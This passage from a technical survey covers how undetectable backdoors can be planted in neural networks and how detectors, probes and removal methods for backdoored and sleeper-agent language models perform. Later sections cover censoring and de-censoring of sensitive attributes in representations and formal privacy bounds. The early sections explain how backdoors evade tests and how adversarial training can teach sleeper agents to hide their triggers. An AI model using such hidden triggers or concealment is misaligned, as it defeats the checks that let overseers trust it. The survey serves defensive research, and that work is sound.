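The face counter has no such protection. Its pictures are 224 by 224 pixels, so a tester who suspected a one-pixel trigger could turn off each of the 50,176 pixels in turn. But an attacker could combine the two ideas and let a valid signature switch on a network that identifies people. The argument about black-box tests should still hold, because it depends on how hard the trigger is to find and not on what the trigger switches on. Accuracy tests and trigger searches that only query the model would then fail to reveal the planted task. Someone who read the weights might still notice the signature check,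 which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide.

Their second construction withstands white-box tests, but only for a simple type of network. It has one hidden layer and computes

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Honest training draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and learns only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker does the same but draws the $g_i$ from a special distribution. These vectors look random, but the dot product of each one with a secret vector $k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to the input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the answer.

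If a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, no efficient test can tell such a network from one trained honestly, even with the weights and the training data. Checking a signed computational graph wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because the attacker changes only the random numbers. The backdoor's one clear weakness is that anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $k$, then use it on any other input.

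A third construction gives a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the most common type of neuron. It relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

The two white-box results rule out a test that works for every training method, as long as their assumptions hold, but they don't show that the face counter is undetectable. Both constructions keep the hidden layer random, whereas ordinary training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether backdoors of this kind can survive such training. The backdoors in both constructions also flip a single answer instead of performing a second task.

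### Whether the assumptions still hold

Continuous Learning With Errors is at least as hard as certain problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, including a new quantum attack. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who assessed the results, reports that the attack works only on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Goldwasser and colleagues' result relies on lattices without that structure. CIRG reports no better quantum attack on these unstructured lattices and no better conventional attack on mainstream systems of either type. Other results in the papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, so the assumption behind the second construction is somewhat better supported than before.

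The theorem behind the signature construction assumes only that a one-way function exists. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. Even if a widely used signature scheme turned out to be weak, the attacker could choose another. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe lattice-based signature checks that fit into a four-layer network.

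The planted clique assumption is separate, and the lattice results don't affect it. All these assumptions remain unproven, as is usual in cryptography.

### What detectors achieve in practice

Undetectable backdoors are possible in theory, but most attackers don't use them, so imperfect detectors may still be useful. The largest test of detectors came from TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. From 2020, research teams had to tell clean models from backdoored ones, usually without the original training data. The tests began with image classifiers and later included language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors.

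The two dominant approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender has comparable models for reference. In large networks, the traces of a backdoor become too faint for it to detect. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful, especially as the models grew. Reese and colleagues also found that methods built for one type of model often failed on another.

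They regard complete removal as an unsolved problem because a defender can reduce the threat but never be sure the model is clean. They are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

Later work is somewhat more encouraging, at least for simple triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Trigger in the Haystack, a Microsoft scanner that doesn't require the defender to know the trigger in advance. Language models memorise some of their training examples, including poisoned ones. The scanner gets the model to reproduce such examples, looks for recurring phrases and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, mainly with fixed triggers, and it has no formal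 guarantee.

The scanner probably works much less well when the trigger is a theme. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic idea on a model whose backdoor responds to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and its tone was wrong for triggering the backdoor. The paper's scoring method ranked that text second, just behind the number 13427. An investigator who read the top of the list might get a useful hint about the topic, but would not find the trigger.

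A defender can watch for the moment when the model starts to misbehave, without finding the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that linear classifiers, or probes, detected this moment in backdoored "sleeper agent" models from their activations. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a misbehaving case gets a higher score than a normal one, was above 99%. Some of the probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting examples that contained no trace of the trigger.

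These probes assume that misbehavior looks different inside the model from ordinary work. That is plausible for a model that suddenly writes insecure code, but less so for a translation model whose planted task only makes it choose slightly different words. The results also may not hold for other model families, or for a backdoor that an attacker has trained to avoid a known probe.

Research on language-switching triggers comes closer to a second task, because the model's output still depends on the text it receives. Lasnier and colleagues suggested that defenders could exploit the overlap between the attention heads that process the trigger and those that normally carry the output language. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that language probes still classified the triggered text as English through most of the later layers. The trigger's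 signal travels in a direction separate from the one that normally represents the language, so a defender who checks those layers for French would miss it. The two findings are compatible because one head can carry several signals.

Features that detect the trigger also don't necessarily control the planted behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch languages when triggered. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features in the attention and feed-forward layers responded reliably to triggered prompts, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off certain features in the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to, could stop it.

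Removal methods have improved as well. Reese and colleagues note that adversarial training sometimes taught the sleeper agents to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour without eliminating it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but must specify what bad behaviour to train against. This is easy for hostile replies but much harder for a planted task that nobody has thought of.

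Two other approaches try to remove unknown backdoors using known ones. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) relies on different backdoors sharing internal mechanisms, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies whether unlearning one trigger also helps against others. A dummy backdoor that produces one fixed reply and a planted task that sorts news articles might detect their triggers in the same way, but the dummy would probably not share the mechanism that sorts the articles.

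## Removing sensitive information from representations

Defences against tampering do not address latent tasks, so a developer who wants to prevent attribute inference has to change what the encoder computes. Song and Shmatikov found that even if a phone sends a server only a gender classifier's representation $z$ of a photo, the server's operator can identify the person from among 500 about a third of the time. Censoring means training the encoder so that nobody can infer a specified attribute, such as identity, from $z$.

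To remove a sensitive attribute from a representation, the developer has to name it in advance and have training examples labelled with it. The developer therefore can't remove attributes that nobody thought of or that don't vary in the training data. For example, a developer with photos of people of only one race can't train the model to remove race, even though the resulting classifier can still reveal it.

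### Two ways to censor

In adversarial training, the developer trains a third network, the discriminator $D$, alongside the encoder $E$ and the classifier $C$. The discriminator tries to predict the attribute $s$ from $z$, and the encoder tries to make it fail:

$$\min_{E,C}\; \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma \log p_D(s \mid z) - \log p_C(y \mid z)\big], \qquad z = E(x)$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives the true attribute a high probability. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this term and the encoder to lower it. The second term is the loss on the main label $y$, and training adjusts both the encoder and the classifier to lower it. The number $\gamma$ sets how much hiding the attribute matters compared with the main task.

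An encoder can also lower the first term by making the discriminator assign high probability to the wrong value. This protects a two-valued attribute poorly, because an attacker can reverse the predictions. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) describes a common alternative that pushes the discriminator to give every value the same probability.

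The information-theoretic method has no discriminator. It looks for the encoder that maximises

$$I(z;y) - \beta I(z;x) - \lambda I(z;s).$$

The first term rewards information about the main label. The second penalises information about the input $x$ of any kind, and the third penalises information about the attribute. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for photographs, so the training code optimises a bound on them. For the third term it uses an identity that holds because $z$ depends on $s$ only through the picture:

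$$I(z;s) = I(z;x) - I(z;x \mid s)$$

The training therefore limits how much $z$ reveals about the picture overall, but rewards whatever $z$ would add for someone who already knew the attribute. To measure that, a decoder network receives both $z$ and $s$ and tries to rebuild the picture. Since the decoder gets the attribute for free, the encoder has no reason to use any of its limited capacity on it. (Song and Shmatikov print the rebuilding term with a minus sign, which would reward bad reconstructions.)

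### What censoring achieved

Song and Shmatikov censored the last hidden layer of their models, then trained a new attack model on the result. Each pair in the table shows main-task accuracy followed by attack accuracy, in per cent.

| Main task and attribute | Guessing the attribute | Uncensored | Adversarial | Information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, race (UTKFace) | 42.5 | 90.4 / 62.2 | 90.2 / 53.3 | 88.2 / 53.3 |
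| Gender, identity (FaceScrub) | 1.4 | 98.8 / 33.7 | 97.9 / 30.2 | 97.7 / 10.6 |
| Indoor or outdoor, type of scene | 1.4 | 91.4 / 31.0 | 90.8 / 12.6 | 89.8 / 2.3 |
| Age, author (tweets) | 6.9 | 76.2 / 38.5 | 58.0 / 34.3 | not tested |
| Review score, author (Yelp) | 15.9 | 57.8 / 33.1 | 56.8 / 27.3 | not tested |
| Mortality risk, age band | 16.0 | 84.3 / 32.5 | 80.2 / 32.0 | 82.6 / 26.6 |
| Identity, whether two heads share a photo | 68.5 | 77.3 / 88.0 | 52.0 / 70.0 | 29.6 / 82.0 |

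Adversarial training barely protected identity in the face models. The information-theoretic method protected it much better and reduced gender accuracy by only about one point. But on the photo albums in the last row, it ruined the main task, and the attack still worked. Two heads from the same photo share lighting and background, and the network may be unable to recognise people if this information is removed.

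Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot suppress what a model has overlearned. The scene classifier is an exception, at least in its last layer, where censoring reduced the attack's accuracy almost to chance and the main task's accuracy by only 1.6 points.

Stronger censoring didn't help much. Raising $\gamma$ damaged the main task on FaceScrub and the tweets but hardly affected the attack, and on UTKFace and Yelp it made the attack more accurate. With the information-theoretic method, raising $\beta$ made the attack less accurate, though too high a value could stop the model from learning its main task. Raising $\lambda$ also stopped the model from learning its main task on three datasets, and it didn't make the attack less accurate. Since $\lambda$ is the weight on the sensitive attribute, this suggests that the method works mostly by removing information about the input in general.

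### De-censoring

An attacker who can run the encoder on their own labelled pictures can partly undo the censoring. In Song and Shmatikov's method, the attacker first trains a separate, uncensored network to predict the attribute from these pictures. Each picture then has two representations, $z$ from the censored encoder and $z_{aux}$ from the uncensored network. The attacker trains a small network $T$ to map $z$ to $z_{aux}$ by minimising $\lVert T(z) - z_{aux} \rVert^2$, and trains an attack model to predict the attribute from $T(z)$. The attacker can then predict the attribute for a stranger's photo using only its censored representation.

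The table shows the accuracy of the attack in per cent, before and after de-censoring.

| Attribute | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, after | Information-theoretic, before | Information-theoretic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 53.3 | 59.4 | 53.3 | 54.3 |
| Identity | 30.2 | 40.4 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Type of scene | 12.6 | 19.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Author of tweet | 34.3 | 36.6 | not tested | not tested |
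| Author of review | 27.3 | 31.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Age band | 32.0 | 32.6 | 26.6 | 27.1 |

(The paper prints gains of 12.24 points for identity and 2.22 for tweets after adversarial censoring, but its own accuracies differ by 10.14 and 2.28.)

After de-censoring, the attack identified people more often from the censored representation (40.4%) than the plain attack had from the uncensored one (33.7%). $T$ can't add information to $z$, so $z$ must already have contained the identity information that the plain attack failed to extract. The plain attack probably understated the leak from the uncensored model too. $T$ may help because it learns from a list of numbers for each picture, while the plain attack learns from a single label.

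De-censoring produced a smaller gain against the information-theoretic method. Song and Shmatikov attribute this to the second term, which removes information about the picture as a whole and leaves less to recover.

### Censoring one layer

Unlike a server that receives only the last layer, someone who holds the whole model can build on any layer. Song and Shmatikov therefore applied adversarial censoring to each of the five layers of the FaceScrub gender classifier in turn, then re-purposed the censored model to recognise identity.

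With $\gamma = 0.5$, censoring the last layer left accuracy on gender unchanged but gave little protection. A model built on the third layer still beat one trained from scratch by 7.4 percentage points, and a model built on the censored layer beat the one trained from scratch by 4.5.

Censoring an earlier layer worked better. With the third layer censored at the same strength, main-task performance fell by 0.6 points and an attacker gained no more than 1.5 points from any layer. But at $\gamma = 1$, censoring that layer reduced main-task performance by 45 points, so a developer would have to tune the strength carefully. The developer would also need to repeat the attack from every layer to know whether the censoring had worked.

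### Why weak tests flatter a defence

During adversarial training, the encoder learns to hide sensitive information from one discriminator. A real attacker starts after training, when the encoder no longer changes, and can look for information the discriminator missed. Low discriminator accuracy is therefore poor evidence of privacy.

A test that uses a model simpler than the discriminator is more likely to miss sensitive information left in the representation. Song and Shmatikov found much more leakage than an earlier paper on censoring had reported. The earlier paper tested with logistic regression, which is weaker than the discriminator the encoder had already learned to fool, while Song and Shmatikov used an attacker model with the same design as the discriminator.

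In *PASS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six methods for hiding gender and identity in motion-sensor recordings. They scored how accurately classifiers could still recover each attribute, on a scale where 0 is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value and 100 is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unprotected data. The methods' own discriminators scored at most 18 on gender and 7 on identity, while a new classifier of moderate size scored 56 to 66 on gender and 31 to 50 on identity. For one method, the scores rose from 0 on both attributes to 64 on gender and 50 on identity.

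*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports that a classifier trained afterwards can recover attributes from censored representations. The causes it gives are discriminators that are too small and attributes that correlate with the main label. Stronger adversarial training reduced the leak in most of its tests, unlike in Song and Shmatikov's.

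A weak adversary can also make a formal guarantee look stronger than it is. In *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019) proved a minimum error for any attacker who sees only the representation $z$. The minimum rises with the uncertainty about the sensitive attribute that remains once $z$ is known. They estimated this uncertainty from the loss of the best adversary they had trained. A weak adversary has a higher loss, which would raise the estimated minimum.

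Defences that add random noise should also be tested against averaging, because an attacker may see several noisy copies of the same representation. Averaging 50 copies with independent noise shrinks the noise by a factor of about seven. *FairNVT* (2026), which adds noise to the part of a vision transformer's representation that carries the sensitive attribute, reports that averaging makes the attribute easier to recover. It also tests attack networks with 3 and 10 hidden layers.

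### Unlearning a named task

Ghorbel and colleagues propose two defences against SnatchML, their attack that matches a model's scores or features with those of known examples. The first, meta-unlearning, is for a developer who knows which second task to prevent. For each batch, the training code takes a normal step to lower the main task's loss, then a small step that raises the loss of the unwanted task:

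$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla \ell_{main}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta' + \beta \nabla \ell_{unwanted}(\theta')$$

(The algorithm as printed adds the second step to the old weights $\theta$, which would discard what the first step had learned.)

They tested the unlearning against SnatchML and against an attacker with enough data to train a network. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with unlearning. The SnatchML results use logits.

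| Main task and unwanted task | Network | Main task | Trained attack | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, identity | Simple convolutional | 94 → 67 | 84 → 12 | 29 → 33 |
| | ResNet-9 | 95 → 62 | 41 → 11 | 21 → 27 |
| | MobileNet | 93 → 77 | 65 → 50 | 24 → 23 |
| Gender, ethnicity | Simple convolutional | 87 → 65 | 51 → 15 | 29 → 27 |
| | ResNet-9 | 88 → 76 | 44 → 16 | 28 → 32 |
| | MobileNet | 85 → 67 | 46 → 45 | 29 → 30 |
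| Pneumonia, type of pneumonia | Simple convolutional | 80 → 63 | 70 → 38 | 54 → 62 |
| | ResNet-9 | 83 → 84 | 65 → 65 | 60 → 63 |
| | MobileNet | 79 → 75 | 67 → 59 | 66 → 60 |

As a result, the main task lost between 12 and 33 points on faces. The matching attack became more accurate in six of the nine cases, so the defence did little against the attack it was meant to stop.

The large falls in the trained attack's accuracy are less impressive than they look, because the attack failed to use information that was clearly still there. After unlearning, it identified people 12% of the time with the simple emotion network, while matching on the same network's logits identified them 33% of the time. The trained attack's 15% accuracy on ethnicity is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five groups. Its 38% on pneumonia is worse than a coin toss, and an attacker who reversed its answers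 would be right 62% of the time. An attacker will use whichever method works best, so the fair comparison is between the best attack before unlearning and the best attack after it. For the simple emotion network, the best attack's accuracy fell from 84% to 33%.

### Shrinking the model

The second defence is to use a narrower network, which doesn't require the developer to name a task. Ghorbel and colleagues had found that wider networks tend to reveal more, so they tried 14 widths between 0.1 and 0.75 times the normal width and picked the one with the best balance between main-task loss and size.

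This worked best for ResNet-9, which kept nearly all its accuracy at a tenth of its width (93.5% on emotions, compared with 93.7%). Matching its logits identified people in the Olivetti photographs 14.4% of the time instead of 23.2%. For the type of pneumonia, the figure fell from 76.4% to 54.1%, close to guessing. (The paper gives these falls as 29% and 38%, which are relative figures in the wrong order.)

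Shrinking the network does much less to hinder an attacker who can see inside it. By matching features, such an attacker still identified the type of pneumonia 75.6% of the time, down from 78.7%. Shrinking MobileNet also gave little protection on faces, perhaps because its design is already compact. Ghorbel and colleagues tested the small networks only against matching, so an attacker who trained a network might do better. Still, a developer loses very little by using a model no larger than the task needs.

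### Newer methods and their attackers

*Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2024) trains an encoder to hide one attribute, keep as much other information as possible for later tasks, and resist small malicious changes to the input. The encoder was tested on hiding gender in celebrity photographs, race in loan records, and gender and marital status in census records. At the strongest setting, an attacker's accuracy at inferring celebrities' gender fell from 81% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing, and accuracy in the other three tests fell to within about a percentage point of guessing. Accuracy on the main tasks fell by 5 to 12 percentage points.

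The improvement over older methods is small. Zhang and colleagues compared their method, without the protection against malicious inputs, with an earlier adversarial method at the same main-task accuracy. The attack predicted gender correctly 71% of the time against their method and 70% against the earlier one, which had the advantage of knowing the main task during training.

They assume an attacker who sees representations but has no access to the encoder. That assumption may suit a hospital that exports data from its own servers, but it doesn't suit the phone example, because the encoder is on every user's phone and the server's operator may well have written it.

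Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, makes the same assumption. Samuelson, an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, describes an encoder that reduces each record to a few numbers, sometimes only two, and argues that nobody can rebuild the original from them. But an attacker can infer one attribute without rebuilding the record, and Samuelson tests this separately on eight datasets. The attack did significantly better than its baseline on two of them, where the attributes were whether a handwritten digit was odd and whether a picture of clothing showed an upper-body garment.

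Both attributes follow from the main label, so any useful representation would reveal them. The digit result also shows that the attack was weak. A simple classifier could identify the digit from the two numbers with 98.6% accuracy, which is enough to tell whether it is odd, but the attack got odd or even right only about 86% of the time. The attack's failure on the other six datasets is therefore limited evidence of privacy.

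Klein and Nabi address the harder problem of hiding which of 10,177 celebrities a photo shows while still predicting 40 attributes such as smiling. They split the encoder's representation into one part for the attributes and one for identity, and discard the identity part after training. With thousands of people, an encoder can raise the discriminator's uncertainty a lot by mixing up people who look nothing alike. Klein and Nabi therefore put half of the target probability on the people most similar to the one in the photo, so the encoder has to hide the differences between lookalikes.

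Accuracy on the attributes was 90%, and a classifier trained afterwards identified the person in 0.7% of the photos. A classifier with about twice the capacity did so in 0.9%. Without the adversarial part, the identification rate was 75%. These are strong results, but 40 attributes can narrow down a person's identity considerably, so a better attack might identify more people. Klein and Nabi say that no test can guarantee protection against every unseen attacker, and they leave people who weren't in the training data to future work.

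Klein and Nabi also hid an object's exact class while revealing its broader group. The attack identified the correct class out of 100 in 16% of cases, compared with the 1% they give as the ideal. However, the classes form 20 groups of five, and their model named the group correctly 82% of the time. Someone who knew only the model's answer and guessed among the five classes in that group would be right about 16% of the time. This suggests that the representation revealed almost nothing beyond the group.

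Chen and colleagues avoid adversarial training. Their method, PASS, replaces each recording or photo with a real one from a pool of 4,096 training examples. A network sets the probability of each replacement so that the result carries little information about the private attribute and a lot about the useful ones. A recording of a woman saying "seven" might be replaced with one of a man saying "seven".

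They gave the attacker the finished system and its training data. On the same scale as before, gender scored 0 in voice recordings and 5 in celebrity photographs, and gender and identity both scored 0 in motion data. The system mostly preserved the useful attributes, although apparent youth scored only 79. They don't measure the harm to the people in the pool, whose real photos or voices the system sends out.

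Information can also leak when the score is 0. In the voice test, speaker identity still scored 50, and identity determines gender. Suppose 80% of speakers are men, and a recording raises the chance that the speaker is a woman from 20% to 45%. The attacker's best guess is still "man", so their accuracy doesn't improve even though they have learned something. When Chen and colleagues set the system to hide identity, age and accent as well, all four scored 0 and the spoken digit scored 99.5.

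*CLOAK* (2025), which disguises data with a diffusion model, did almost as well against a similar attacker. A classifier trained on the disguised data and the true labels predicted gender with 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tests like these cover only the attributes the researchers chose, and censoring one attribute can make another leak more. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) reports this "whack-a-mole" effect after censoring the attribute that leaked most.

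## Why privacy guarantees for representations are hard to obtain

Tests of censoring always use particular attacks, so a good result may only mean that the attacks were weak. A guarantee has to cover every possible attacker, including one with unlimited data and computing power. Researchers have proved a few such guarantees, along with limits on what any encoder can achieve, both for a single named attribute and for all attributes at once.

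### The cost of hiding one attribute

Suppose a phone sends a server a representation $z$, from which the server predicts whether the user has a high income. The developer wants to hide the user's sex. In the population, 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes. If $z$ reveals nothing about sex, the server has to predict "high income" equally often for men and women. If it does so 20% of the time, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the men and 10% of the women. However often it predicts "high income", the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points.

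Zhao and colleagues proved a general bound of this type for a main label and an attribute $A$ that each have two values. They measure the leak by the attacker's advantage,

$$\mathrm{ADV} = \max_h \big| \Pr(h(z) = 1 \mid A = 1) - \Pr(h(z) = 1 \mid A = 0) \big|,$$

where $h$ ranges over every possible attack. The advantage is 0 if $z$ reveals nothing about $A$ and 1 if some attack can always tell the two groups apart. Let $\mathrm{Err}_0$ and $\mathrm{Err}_1$ be the main-task error rates in the two groups. As long as $\mathrm{ADV} \le D_{JS}$,

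$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{D_{JS}} - \sqrt{\mathrm{ADV}}\Big)^2.$$

Here $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the main label's distributions in the two groups. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

The proof shows that the distance between the true labels in the two groups is at most the sum of three distances: between the true and predicted labels in the first group, between the predicted labels in the two groups, and between the predicted and true labels in the second group. The classifier's errors limit the first and third distances, and the leak limits the second. If the groups have very different true labels, a classifier with few errors must therefore have a large leak.

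The bound is correct but loose. In the income example, $D_{JS}$ is about 0.047, so a perfectly hidden attribute costs at least 2.3 points according to the formula, while the direct argument gives 20. Applying the same three steps to the rates themselves gives a simpler bound, which is never weaker for labels with two values:

$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \ge \big| \Pr(Y = 1 \mid A = 0) - \Pr(Y = 1 \mid A = 1) \big| - \mathrm{ADV}$$

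An advantage of 5 points would thus lower the minimum from 20 points to 15.

Zhang and colleagues give a similar bound, which subtracts a multiple of the advantage from the difference in rates. They state it for the overall error rate, but it can only hold for the sum of the two groups' error rates. If the label and the attribute were identical and both values equally common, hiding the attribute would reduce the classifier to guessing, so it would be wrong half the time, whereas their formula implies it would be wrong every time.

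In all these bounds, the loss of accuracy comes from the correlation between label and attribute. If men and women were equally likely to have high incomes, the minimum error would be zero, and the bounds would not rule out an encoder that hides sex without losing accuracy on income. The bounds therefore can't explain why censoring failed in experiments where the attribute was only weakly related to the label. The training methods may have been at fault, or the two tasks may have needed the same features.

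Zhao and colleagues' guarantee against attackers is also loose. If $H$ is the uncertainty about the attribute, in bits, that remains once $z$ is known, every attacker must be wrong at least this often:

$$\Pr(\hat{A} \ne A) \ge \frac{H}{2 \log_2 (6/H)}$$

Even if $z$ reveals nothing and both values are equally common, so that $H = 1$, the formula gives a minimum error of 19%, when the true minimum is 50%. A developer who relies on this formula therefore cannot guarantee that attackers will be right less than 81% of the time. Zhang and colleagues use the same formula, although the attack they ran on their most protected celebrity photographs was right only 57% of the time.

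### Revealing nothing but the task

A developer can't list every attribute that someone may later want to infer, so some researchers have proposed that a representation should contain only what the task needs. The idea comes from computer security, where Saltzer and Schroeder proposed in 1975 that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. They called this the principle of least privilege. Stadler and colleagues first formalized the principle for machine learning in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*.

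A task's label can itself reveal other attributes, which is called the task's fundamental leakage. In LFWA+, a set of 13,143 photographs of faces, the label "attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with the label "male". A server that received only the "attractive" label for a person could therefore guess their sex slightly better than without it. No encoder can prevent this if the server is to learn the label.

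The least-privilege principle limits only what the representation adds. It compares an attacker who knows the representation $Z$ and the label $Y$ with one who knows only $Y$. A representation satisfies the principle with parameter $\gamma$ if, for every attribute $S$,

$$\Pr[\hat{S}(Z, Y) = S] \;\le\; 2^\gamma \cdot \Pr[\hat{S}(Y) = S],$$

where $\hat{S}$ is the best possible guess from the information in brackets. With $\gamma = 0$, the representation adds nothing to the label. With $\gamma = 1$, it can at most double the chance of guessing any attribute correctly.

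Stadler and colleagues measure usefulness on the same scale, as the gain in accuracy over always guessing the most common label:

$$I_\infty(Y; Z) = \log_2 \frac{\Pr[Y = \hat{Y}(Z)]}{\max_y \Pr[Y = y]}$$

Their theorem assumes that every label is possible for every input, however unlikely. Under this assumption, a representation that satisfies the principle with parameter $\gamma$ cannot have a utility above $\gamma$. Perfect privacy ($\gamma = 0$) therefore requires a representation that is constant or pure noise. The theorem applies to every encoder, whatever its design or training method.

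Stadler and colleagues consider the assumption realistic for subjective labels, such as emotions or whether a face is smiling, and for data with human labelling errors.

### Maximal leakage and the proof

The principle covers every attribute, including ones nobody has thought of, so one can't check it by going through a list. The proof instead uses maximal leakage, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing $Z$ can raise the chance of guessing any attribute of the input $X$. A leak of $\ell$ bits can multiply that chance by at most $2^\ell$. The limit stays the same if the attacker makes several guesses or chooses the attribute only after seeing $Z$. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) introduced this measure for side channels, such as the timing of keystrokes.

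Issa and colleagues argue that mutual information, the more common measure, can understate serious leaks. For example, suppose one system reveals an entire random 80-bit secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, while another always reveals the first 11 bits. Measured by mutual information, the second system leaks slightly more, 11 bits against 10.2. But an attacker can guess the whole secret at least one time in eight with the first system, and only one time in $2^{69}$ with the second. Maximal leakage is about 77 bits for the first system and 11 for the second.

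Although the definition covers infinitely many attributes, the result has a short formula:

$$\mathcal{L}(X \to Z) = \log_2 \sum_z \max_x P(z \mid x)$$

For each possible output $z$, one finds the input most likely to produce it, notes the probability, and adds up these probabilities over all outputs. If the attacker already knows the label, the formula becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(X \to Z \mid Y) = \log_2 \max_y \sum_z \max_{x \text{ possible with } y} P(z \mid x).$$

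The only change is that, for each label, the search covers only the inputs that can have it. If every input can have every label, the search still covers all the inputs, so the two formulas give the same number and knowing the label does not reduce the worst-case leak.

The rest of the proof is short. The representation is connected to the label only through the input, so it can't help anyone guess the label by a larger factor than its maximal leakage about the input. Therefore

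$$I_\infty(Y; Z) \le \mathcal{L}(X \to Z) = \mathcal{L}(X \to Z \mid Y) \le \gamma.$$

### From one bit to 128 numbers

Suppose an encoder reduces each photograph to one bit. Both values are equally common, and the label equals the bit 90% of the time, whatever else the photograph shows. The utility is $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.85 bits. Some photographs always produce a 0 and others always produce a 1, so the sum in the formula is $1 + 1 = 2$ and the maximal leakage is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The leakage is still 1 bit when the attacker knows the label, because both values of the bit can occur with either label. The encoder therefore satisfies the principle only if $\gamma$ is at least 1.

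One bit is a small leak in absolute terms. An attacker trying to identify someone among 1,000 equally likely people has a 0.1% chance of guessing correctly, and the bit can raise this to at most 0.2%.

Ten photographs produce ten bits, which have 1,024 possible combinations. These bits can multiply the attacker's chance of guessing correctly by up to 1,024, enough in principle to single out one person in 1,000. How close a real attack gets to this limit depends on what the bit represents. If it shows whether someone has a beard, ten photographs of the same person taken on the same day will reveal little more than one photograph would.

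Real representations are much larger. The maximal leakage of a deterministic encoder is the logarithm of the number of different outputs it can produce. If the encoder outputs 128 numbers and an attacker could see only whether each is positive or negative, the limit would already be 128 bits, which allows the attacker's chance of guessing correctly to grow by a factor of about $3 \times 10^{38}$. That limit is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

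Leakage is also hard to measure from samples. Issa and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed to estimate it grows without limit as the rarest possible input becomes less likely, and any particular photograph is extremely unlikely. An auditor can bound the leakage from a one-bit encoder by counting its possible outputs, but can't prove by testing that a rich representation is safe against every inference.

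### Which attribute leaks?

The theorem proves that some attribute leaks, but not that identity or race does. For the one-bit encoder, a construction that Issa and colleagues call "shattering" gives an example of a leaking attribute. It splits the likely cases into many equally unlikely ones, so an attacker without the representation has no good guess.

Let $S$ have ten values. If the label and the bit disagree, which happens 10% of the time, $S$ is 10. If they agree, $S$ is a random number from 1 to 9. All ten values are equally likely, so an attacker who knows only the label guesses correctly 10% of the time. An attacker who also has the bit can see whether the two agree. If they disagree, $S$ must be 10, and if they agree, there are nine values to choose from. This attacker is right

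$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.2$$

of the time, twice as often. But all that the bit has revealed is whether this photograph has an unusual label, which would rarely harm anyone.

The attribute $S$ depends on the label as well as the photograph, which the formal definition allows. In the example of 1,000 people, if half have each value of the bit, the label alone raises the attacker's chance of naming the right person from 0.1% to 0.18%. The bit raises it to 0.2%, a further factor of only 1.11. No other property of the photograph can increase the attacker's chance by a larger factor in this example, because an attacker who treats the label as the bit is right 90% of the time. If the definition allowed only properties of the photograph, the encoder would satisfy the principle with $\gamma \approx 0.15$ despite its utility of 0.85, and the theorem would be false. The theorem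 therefore depends on counting attributes that involve the label's errors.

The theorem also doesn't apply if the label is a fixed function of the input, as the number of faces in a clear picture might be. The encoder can then send only the label, which satisfies the principle with $\gamma = 0$. This leaves the server with nothing to compute, so sending only the label helps only if the phone can run the whole model.

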